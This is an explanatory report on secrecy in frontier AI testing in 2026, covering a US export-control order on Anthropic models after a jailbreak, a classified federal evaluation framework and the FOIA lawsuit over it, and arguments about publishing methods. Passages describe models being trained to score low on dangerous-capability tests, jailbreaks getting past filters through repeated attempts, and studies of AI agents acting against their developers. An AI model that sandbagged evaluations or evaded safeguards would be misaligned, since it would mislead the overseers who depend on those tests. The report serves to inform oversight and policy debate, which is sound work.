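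Anthropic also reported that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This statement is the closest available to an official technical assessment, but it comes from the company whose safeguards were tested. Anthropic does not describe what CAISI tried, how many attempts it made or how the two sets of safeguards compared. If CAISI thought the old safeguards were already extraordinarily strong, the government must have had some other reason for the order or have judged the Amazon finding differently at first.

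To make the next dispute easier to resolve, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's own account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first of these. A government that used such a scale could publish its scores without describing the technique.

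Other governments had less information than Anthropic. UK AISI had helped test Fable 5 before the launch, so Britain had its own findings. But the order applied to all foreign nationals, with no exception mentioned for allied officials, and Anthropic had shut off the models for its customers everywhere. A government without a testing institute had only press reports and Anthropic's account.

### OpenAI's limited launch

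OpenAI faced a milder restriction that month, when two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked it to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

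Accounts differ on how much control the government had. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the government had to clear customers before they could use the model. In its launch announcement, OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government about its partners' participation. It added that it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default".

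| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of restriction | Binding export-control order | Request from two White House offices |
| Timing | Three days after launch | Before launch |
| Who could use the model | No customers at first; approved organisations could use Mythos 5 from 26 June | A small group of partners known to the government |
| CAISI's part | Tested the old and new safeguards | Ran additional tests |
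| End of restriction | 30 June | General release on 9 July |

OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions while CAISI ran its tests. A source then told Axios that the administration had given the company the "green light". A White House official denied this in a statement to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026): "No such permission is required or granted." According to the official, companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

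Neither Axios nor OpenAI said what CAISI had tested in those weeks or what result had satisfied the government. A rival preparing a similar model would have learned to expect questions, but not which abilities would raise concerns.

### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The official was referring to Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. The order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models and deciding which are "covered frontier models". According to Mondaq, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, makes the final decision.

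Participating developers give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", organisations that get early access. The order is about cyber capabilities, so a company could follow it fully without the government testing whether its model helps with biological weapons or political manipulation.

Taking part is voluntary, and the order rules out mandatory licences. But Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they did not take part. After what had happened to Anthropic, a company would take a considerable risk by refusing.

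The White House announced in early August that the framework was ready. It would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On 4 August officials went through the text with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies.

*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that there were no plans to publish the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected that a country could not regulate such an important technology with rules that were both secret and voluntary. The text was still unavailable more than a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

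CNN's Gold reported in *‘It feels like early COVID’* that even after AI companies saw the text, people inside them were still confused about which kinds of models the government would review.

### The lawsuit over the records

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records. It also asked which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government had. On 1 September it sued two White House offices and the Commerce and Treasury departments. In its proposed court order, Protect Democracy (2026) asked for the records by the end of September, with an index justifying anything withheld.

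The government sent 132 pages within two weeks. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the pages revealed the framework only "very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework's text, the identity of the trusted partners, the legal authority, and the terms on which companies join a related information-sharing scheme.

On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a blog post based on the government's letter and index, gives the details.

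| Withheld records | Pages | Government's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privacy of internal advice |
| A draft executive order from May, including discussion of legal authority | 7 | The privacy of internal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

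The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It also claimed that it could not separate out any part of the records for release. This claim is plausible for the names of partners, which the government took from customer lists that companies had supplied in confidence. It is less plausible for the framework, which at seven pages is too short to contain many test tasks and so probably consists mostly of definitions and procedures. Officials could perhaps have published an outline of those and removed the passages that reveal what the NSA looks for.

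The 28 messages in the index run from 25 June to 17 September, so ten weeks after the general release of GPT-5.6 the government was still telling companies which partners could have early access. The government evidently has a say in who gets a model first, even if companies are free to choose their launch dates, as the White House insisted in July.

Protect Democracy's main worry is favouritism. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies can sell their products, and to whom, without oversight from Congress or outside experts. The group supports rigorous safety testing but does not trust this administration to apply secret rules fairly. Officials' defenders told Gold that the government needed to stay flexible because the technology changes fast. That is a good reason to revise the rules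 often, but it does not explain why the current version has to be secret.

Mingyan Liu makes a more technical criticism in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). She points out that the NSA director both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. She proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money, should assess the evaluations, and that the government should publish its criteria for trusted partners. The benchmark itself would remain classified so that outside review would not reveal the tests.

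In early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal among the documents it reviewed. Congress had not set public rules either. Gold reported that lawmakers had debated AI regulation without passing a general law, though at least two bipartisan bills were making progress.

### Limits on what CAISI can publish

CAISI could explain the government's tests to the public better than most agencies, since it runs many of them and has agreements with all the leading American companies. On 5 May it announced its newest agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which Axios covered at the time in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). According to Gold's sources, CAISI deleted the announcement a few days later because the White House said it would conflict with the coming executive order. The White House then told CAISI to stop communicating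 with the public and stay out of meetings with other agencies.

According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, The Wall Street Journal separately reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, but they agree on the main point. The pause could be temporary, and an administration might reasonably want agencies to settle their roles before they publish. But it still leaves outsiders without stage-by-stage results for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 like those CAISI published for Kimi K3.

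CAISI kept testing models, according to two sources quoted in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, but its evaluations seem to have had little influence on what happened to those models. No agency or company is legally required to act on its findings. CAISI is also small, with about 30 staff and a budget of less than $15 million a year, while UK AISI has three times as many staff.

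In November the agency's independence also came into question. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the agency, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If CAISSI answered to an office with a stake in a model's release, readers would have less reason to trust it to provide the kind of attestation STREAM requires for withheld details.

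### Who tests first

The evidence is weakest on the order in which governments get access. Stan reported in September that the US government wanted to examine new OpenAI and Anthropic models before UK AISI did. This single report does not establish that the companies agreed. A government might have good reasons for such a request. If a model can find serious flaws in American military or financial systems, officials would want to fix them before foreign testers learn of them.

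The effect on Britain would depend on timing. OpenAI's outside testers get two to three weeks at most, while the American review under the executive order can take up to 30 days. If the reviews ran one after the other and the company kept to its launch date, UK AISI might get only a few days, or have to wait until after the release. Both governments had tested Fable 5's safeguards before it came out.

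If UK AISI started testing later, the public would also lose information, because the institute publishes some of its results and was the only outside tester listed for Claude Opus 4.7. A new model could go on sale before anyone outside the United States had examined it, and readers could wait longer for an account the company did not write.

### Does government testing have to be secret?

Government involvement made the testing deeper. After the suspension, Anthropic promised designated agencies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, technical staff to work alongside the testers, and significant computing power. It also promised to send officials its reports on misuse before publishing them. Few outside researchers could expect such terms. Anthropic asked for "a durable, transparent process" in return, but the company can't publish the government's standards itself.

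These three cases cover only a few months under one administration, so they don't support general conclusions about government testing. They are also connected, since officials cited the executive order as the reason for limiting CAISI's announcements. Anthropic's relationship with the government was also unusual, because the Defense Department had declared the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. That dispute may have made the June order harsher, though the request to OpenAI suggests that it was not the only cause.

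People without clearance also cannot tell from these cases whether the secret tests are any good. The NSA's benchmark may be excellent or poor, and its reviewers may have found dangers that companies missed.

The most useful comparison is with Britain. UK AISI also keeps some findings private, but it published its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview in the same spring that CAISI took down its announcement. Epoch AI used the UK evaluation to check Anthropic's claims.

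## Arguments for and against publishing the methods

AI companies' main argument for secrecy is that publishing too much detail about how they run tests or how their safeguards work could help malicious users get round those safeguards. In closed-door talks with Boulanin and colleagues, several representatives of major companies said they had to guard against this information hazard, so they preferred to share such details only with other companies and government bodies.

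The worry is plausible, but the account of the talks includes no example of a published test that helped an attacker and does not record how much detail the representatives considered too much. Some parts of a risk assessment method are far more dangerous to publish than others.

### What counts as an information hazard

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The hazard can come from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or from a general idea, because learning that something is possible may encourage others to attempt it. Bostrom also describes an "attention hazard". Attackers have many options and must work out which are the most promising, so pointing out the best ones saves them that work, even if every fact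 is already public.

Bostrom separately classifies hazards by their effects. In an enemy hazard, information makes an adversary more dangerous, while in a competitiveness hazard it helps a rival who may intend no harm. Both fit his definition of an information hazard, which therefore covers a company losing customers because a competitor copied its methods. When a company uses the term to justify secrecy, readers still need to know whether the secrecy protects the public or the company. Bostrom did not try to weigh these harms against the benefits of information, so showing that something is an information hazard does not settle whether to publish it.

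Publishing test questions with their answers poses the clearest risk. Correct answers to questions about weapons are useful to an attacker, and a few hundred questions that specialists chose because they cover the hardest steps would also show the attacker what to study. Some benchmarks do not pose this risk because they consist of ordinary laboratory problems that researchers have already published.

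Publishing a threat model in general terms is mostly harmless. Companies already write in their frameworks that they worry about novices making known biological weapons. Publishing a detailed scenario is riskier because it may amount to an expert's list of the most promising ways to cause harm. Bostrom warns that the better defenders identify their greatest weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy.

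With elicitation, too, some details are safe to publish and others are not. A company reveals little that could be misused by disclosing that it tested a helpful-only model, allowed ten attempts per question and let the model search the web. But the exact prompts that drew out a hidden ability might also work on the released model.

Scores and thresholds contain no instructions. An attacker could use a high score to choose which model to try, but companies advertise their models' abilities anyway, and an attacker can test several models directly. It is hard to see how anyone could use a threshold of, say, 55 per cent to do harm.

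Publishing a detailed description of a safeguard can help people get around it. Boston Dynamics told Boulanin and colleagues that it had developed ways to detect when someone has armed one of its robot dogs, or when there is gunfire nearby. Knowing that these detectors exist may deter misuse, but knowing exactly what triggers them would help someone evade them.

Bostrom adds that clumsy secrecy can backfire, because an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable. A company that normally prints a sample question would give such a hint if it blacked one out. It could avoid this by deciding in advance which kinds of detail to always withhold.

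His paper also leaves out harm from false information, such as a claim that a dangerous medicine is safe. A reassuring score from a poor test causes the same kind of harm, and publishing the method is one way to prevent it.

### Leaked questions and training for the test

A test published online can end up in a later model's training data, which would make that model's score unreliable. This is a good reason not to publish a whole test, but it hardly justifies withholding a sample. If a company publishes one question out of 200, a model that memorises it can gain at most half a percentage point, and the company can leave that question out of the score.

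Testers can detect whether a model was trained on their published questions by keeping other questions private. Suppose they publish 100 questions and withhold 100 equally difficult ones. If a later model answers 80 per cent of the public questions correctly but only 60 per cent of the private ones, its training data probably included the public set, since chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 500 comparisons.

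A company can also deliberately train a model for a test. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that companies have tried several versions of a model to find one that suits a particular benchmark, and they worry that something similar could happen with safety tests. Companies want high scores on most benchmarks but may prefer low ones on tests for dangerous abilities, so a company could train its model to do badly on the exact topics in the test while leaving related abilities intact. This kind of training makes a model look safer than it is, unlike accidental leaks, which make it look more dangerous.

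Keeping the questions from the public does not prevent that, because a company that writes or runs its own test already has them. Outside testers can prevent it by keeping some questions from the company.

McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests on its diesel cars as a warning about safety claims that nobody checks. Volkswagen's software recognised the official test, which followed a fixed and public procedure, and reduced emissions only while the test was running. Researchers uncovered the problem by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. They knew from the published test what the cars were supposed to achieve, but they needed a test that Volkswagen had not prepared for to discover the cheating.

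### Trade secrets and classified tests

Companies may also regard their methods as trade secrets, which both the Seoul commitments and the American state laws let them protect. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety: some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. Its examples of commercially sensitive information, computing power and training, concern how the company builds its models and have little to do with how it tests whether they could help make a weapon.

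Some testing methods have commercial value. A good elicitation technique can also improve an ordinary product, and a company that spends heavily on a test may resent giving it to competitors for free. But commercial value is a much less convincing reason to withhold the number of questions, experts' scores, thresholds and refusals. OpenAI published all of these for its main biological tests of GPT-6 Astra while competing with companies that disclosed less.

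Trade secrecy is also a weaker argument against confidential review than against publication. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the specialists they hire to attack their computer systems. Contracts govern what those people may do with it.

When a government classifies a test, such as one about nuclear weapons, the company cannot legally publish it. However, officials can sometimes write a less sensitive version, as the US nuclear agency did with its list of warning signs for Anthropic's classifier. Classification is harder to justify for general procedures, which probably make up most of the US government's unpublished testing framework.

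### The argument about speeding up rivals

The most prominent dispute over this argument concerns the speed of AI research rather than misuse. METR had extensive access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the speedup.

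Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

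METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement as well as its honesty. METR's disclosure at least shows them how much they are missing. By contrast, the evidence behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is much easier to assess. That report covered the risk that AI agents inside four companies might act against their developers' wishes, and METR could state that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from the exceptions it noted.

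Confidential access allowed METR to correct an impression left by the public version of an Anthropic report. Anthropic published the report, on the risks from its models, in August and gave METR a private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

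In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a post on a consultancy's blog, Brinsa (2026) compares the public and private versions. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. It also thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public sentence was not false, but readers could easily have thought the figure was comfortably below two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

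On 27 November, Liam Byrne, the chair of a British House of Commons committee, asked for the unredacted METR report. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, because the information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify and called this "a trade-off".

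Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material but argued that Anthropic could still give it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

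Anthropic's argument is partly about safety. If faster AI research is dangerous, helping every competitor to speed up could make matters worse. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's lead, so outsiders cannot tell which reason Anthropic acted on when it chose what to remove. The argument is also weaker against Byrne's request, because a parliamentary committee does not develop AI. Anthropic would have to show that the committee might leak the report, or that even a small chance of a leak was too dangerous.

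Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold methods for testing misuse. A rival could not train a better model by learning how many virology questions Anthropic asks or what score it would consider worrying. The main exceptions are elicitation techniques and the details of how a company trains a helpful-only model.

### What publication achieves that private access does not

Supporters of publication argue that outsiders can find mistakes. SecureBio, for instance, showed that an easier version of its virology test had hidden the improvement in OpenAI's o3. McCaslin and colleagues write that several teams, inside and outside the company, often run the tests under intense time pressure before a launch, which is a reason to expect more mistakes.

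Private reviewers are better placed to find some errors, such as a wrong answer in the marking key, which nobody can spot without reading the questions. But few people get such access, and the company usually chooses them. The METR researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outside evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can judge the evaluators too. Otherwise, a company could hire a lenient evaluator without anyone noticing. Scientists who don't work for AI companies also gain much less from rapid progress, so they may weigh safety against speed differently.

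Cotra was writing in a personal capacity about the risk of people losing control of AI, not about misuse. Evidence about biological weapons is more likely than evidence about loss of control to contain something an attacker could use, so her argument applies better to methods than to the contents of tests. Six weeks after her essay, her organisation could not meet her standard because of the redactions in the Anthropic assessment.

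Comparing companies requires either published methods or one reviewer with access to every company. METR took the second approach in early 2026, when it assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Publication costs less and lets anyone make the comparison, including people no company would invite. But outsiders cannot always repeat a published test, because, as McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge, even a very detailed report may describe private models or software that outsiders cannot obtain.

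Most of the details needed for a fair comparison are harmless to publish, such as how many attempts the model had and which tools it could use. Keeping them secret makes it easier for companies to choose flattering comparisons. According to McCaslin and colleagues, some companies have compared their models with out-of-date scores from competitors.

Publication also makes it harder for a company to move a threshold after seeing the results. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. A private reviewer who receives the threshold before the test can enforce it almost as well, if the reviewer is allowed to announce a breach. METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the early warning threshold became public only because METR could publish its view. If an evaluator has access but must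 stay silent, customers and lawmakers will not learn of any problems it finds.

Private access is a poor substitute for publication when the aim is to help less experienced developers. The Frontier Model Forum, which large companies' representatives praised as a place to exchange information, leaves out most of the industry. Cotra is more sceptical of private exchange even among large companies, writing that sharing details with competitors is socially and legally awkward and that a private programme for sharing evidence has proved very difficult. In her experience, researchers mainly learn about other companies' safety work from public documents, which often lack the practical detail they need.

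The two accounts are compatible, since companies may find the Forum more useful than any other private channel and still learn more from each other's publications. A small firm outside the Forum can often learn about other companies' methods only from what they publish. A careless or hostile developer could read the same documents, but a description of how to measure a danger is far less useful for causing harm than the dangerous answers themselves.

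States without testing bodies could use published methods to decide how seriously to take a company's conclusion. This matters most for models that anyone can download, because the developer usually cannot withdraw a model once copies have spread. McCaslin and colleagues argue that good evidence helps governments avoid both too much caution and too little. But a ministry without specialists may not be able to interpret such evidence. Boulanin and colleagues recommend that international organisations help states pool resources for testing, which would give smaller countries expertise in addition to the published documents.

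Relying on companies to share information privately with governments is risky even for countries that have experts. In September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. Britain has one of the largest government testing bodies in the world. If a company can turn Britain down, a less influential country has little reason to expect private access.

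### Should a safeguard work even if attackers understand it?

Security engineers have long faced a similar problem. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. Following his principle, engineers still assume that attackers will eventually learn how a system works, so they keep secret only a small part that they can replace.

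In an AI test, the subject, format, scoring rule, number of attempts and threshold correspond to the system, and the individual questions correspond to the key. A company can publish the design, keep most of the questions private and replace any that leak. The comparison is imperfect because specialists need much longer to write a new set of questions than an engineer needs to change a key. A dangerous question and its answer also remain dangerous after the company stops using them.

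The principle applies less well to safeguards. A modern cipher may have more than 10³⁸ possible keys, so an attacker cannot try them all. A filter that stops 99 per cent of harmful requests is much weaker, because someone who makes 100 attempts will probably get through at least once. Attackers can therefore find a filter's weaknesses by experimenting, even if the company publishes nothing about its design.

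Secrecy slows attackers down, which gives the company time to notice suspicious accounts and close them. Publishing a list of known blind spots would remove that delay. But a company can describe the kinds of safeguards it uses, how testers attacked them and how often they failed without revealing the phrases or settings that trigger them. A company that believes its safeguards would fail once attackers understood the general design has reason to doubt those safeguards.

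Software companies often keep a flaw secret until they have fixed it, then publish the details. An AI company can do the same with a flaw in a filter on its own servers. But it cannot repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so a way to bypass an open model's safeguards may never become safe to publish.

### Between full publication and secrecy

Boulanin and colleagues warn academics against treating publication as a choice between fully open and fully closed. Researchers can leave out dangerous details, release a less capable version of their work or restrict access to trusted partners. AI companies have similar options, which work better together because each addresses a different weakness.

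The easiest option is for a company to publish one example question with the dangerous parts removed. Readers can then see whether the test requires practical reasoning or recall of isolated facts. However, they cannot tell whether the example is typical, and the company might choose its most impressive one. An outside reviewer could address this by picking the question at random from those that are safe to publish once redacted.

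Having a trusted outsider vouch for an assessment protects more information but requires more trust. A useful statement would specify what the outsider read, what it was not allowed to see and whether the missing details affected the conclusion. METR's redaction statements cover part of this, but METR found some of Anthropic's redactions hard to describe without revealing what had been redacted.

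Publishing a summary and giving regulators a fuller version suits information that officials need to act on. However, the company writes the summary, which can be truthful and still leave out a lot, as when "not yet by a factor of 2" describes an estimate just under two. A regulator or reviewer who has read both versions should therefore be free to say whether the summary is misleading.

Delayed release works for information that becomes less sensitive with time, such as retired questions about harmless laboratory work or flaws that developers have fixed. A company can publish a cryptographic hash of a document in advance to prove later that it has not altered the document, as Anthropic did with its findings about software flaws. A hash alone would not hide a short secret such as a threshold, because anyone could hash every whole-number percentage from 0 to 100 and look for a match. The company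 would have to add a long random string before hashing and reveal the string later.

Giving vetted reviewers access allows the most thorough checks. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. This could close much of the gap between what the company and outsiders know. But Anthropic selected the reviewer, and the November assessment shows how much evidence can remain hidden from the public even when a reviewer has seen it.

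### One biological test, four audiences

Imagine a company that wants to know whether its model could help a novice solve problems in a virology laboratory. Specialists write 150 questions, some of which touch on dangerous work. The company decides in advance that a score of 55 per cent would call for stronger safeguards. It tests a helpful-only version, which answers 78 questions correctly, or 52 per cent. The company could share the method like this:

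| Audience | What it would receive | What it could check |
|---|---|---|
| The public, including states without a testing body | The general threat model, number and type of questions, number of attempts, score, threshold, experts' scores, one redacted question and a reviewer's statement | How close the model came to the threshold, and whether the comparison with experts was fair |
| Other developers | The public version, plus scoring software and prompts that reviewers consider harmless | Whether their own models do better or worse on a similar test |
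| Vetted reviewers | Every question and answer, the model's responses and the helpful-only model | Whether the questions were sound and the testers brought out the model's full ability |
| The home government's testing institute | The reviewers' material, plus detailed threat scenarios and the safeguard design | Whether the scenarios match what officials know about real attackers, and whether the safeguards hold |

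Suppose a reviewer finds that the answer key is wrong for 15 of the 150 questions, and that the model had received credit for only three of them. Without those 15 questions, the model has 75 correct answers out of 135, or 55.6 per cent, and crosses the threshold. A member of the public could not have found this error from one redacted question. But because the company has published the threshold, everyone can see that the correction puts the model over it, and the company would have to explain any decision to release the model without stronger safeguards.

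The public might catch a problem that the reviewers could miss if they concentrated on the answers. For example, a virologist reading the report could notice that the experts had 15 minutes per question while the model could search the web for hours. The virologist could object to this without seeing any dangerous material.

A year later, the company could retire 20 questions, ask the government's institute to remove any that were still hazardous, and publish the rest with the model's answers. Readers could then judge whether the test had measured practical skill. If the company had published a hash of the full set at the start, it could later let a new reviewer confirm that nobody had replaced weak questions with better ones.

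This requires the company to let the reviewer publish the corrected score of 55.6 per cent, even on the day before the launch, but the public does not need to see any dangerous answers.
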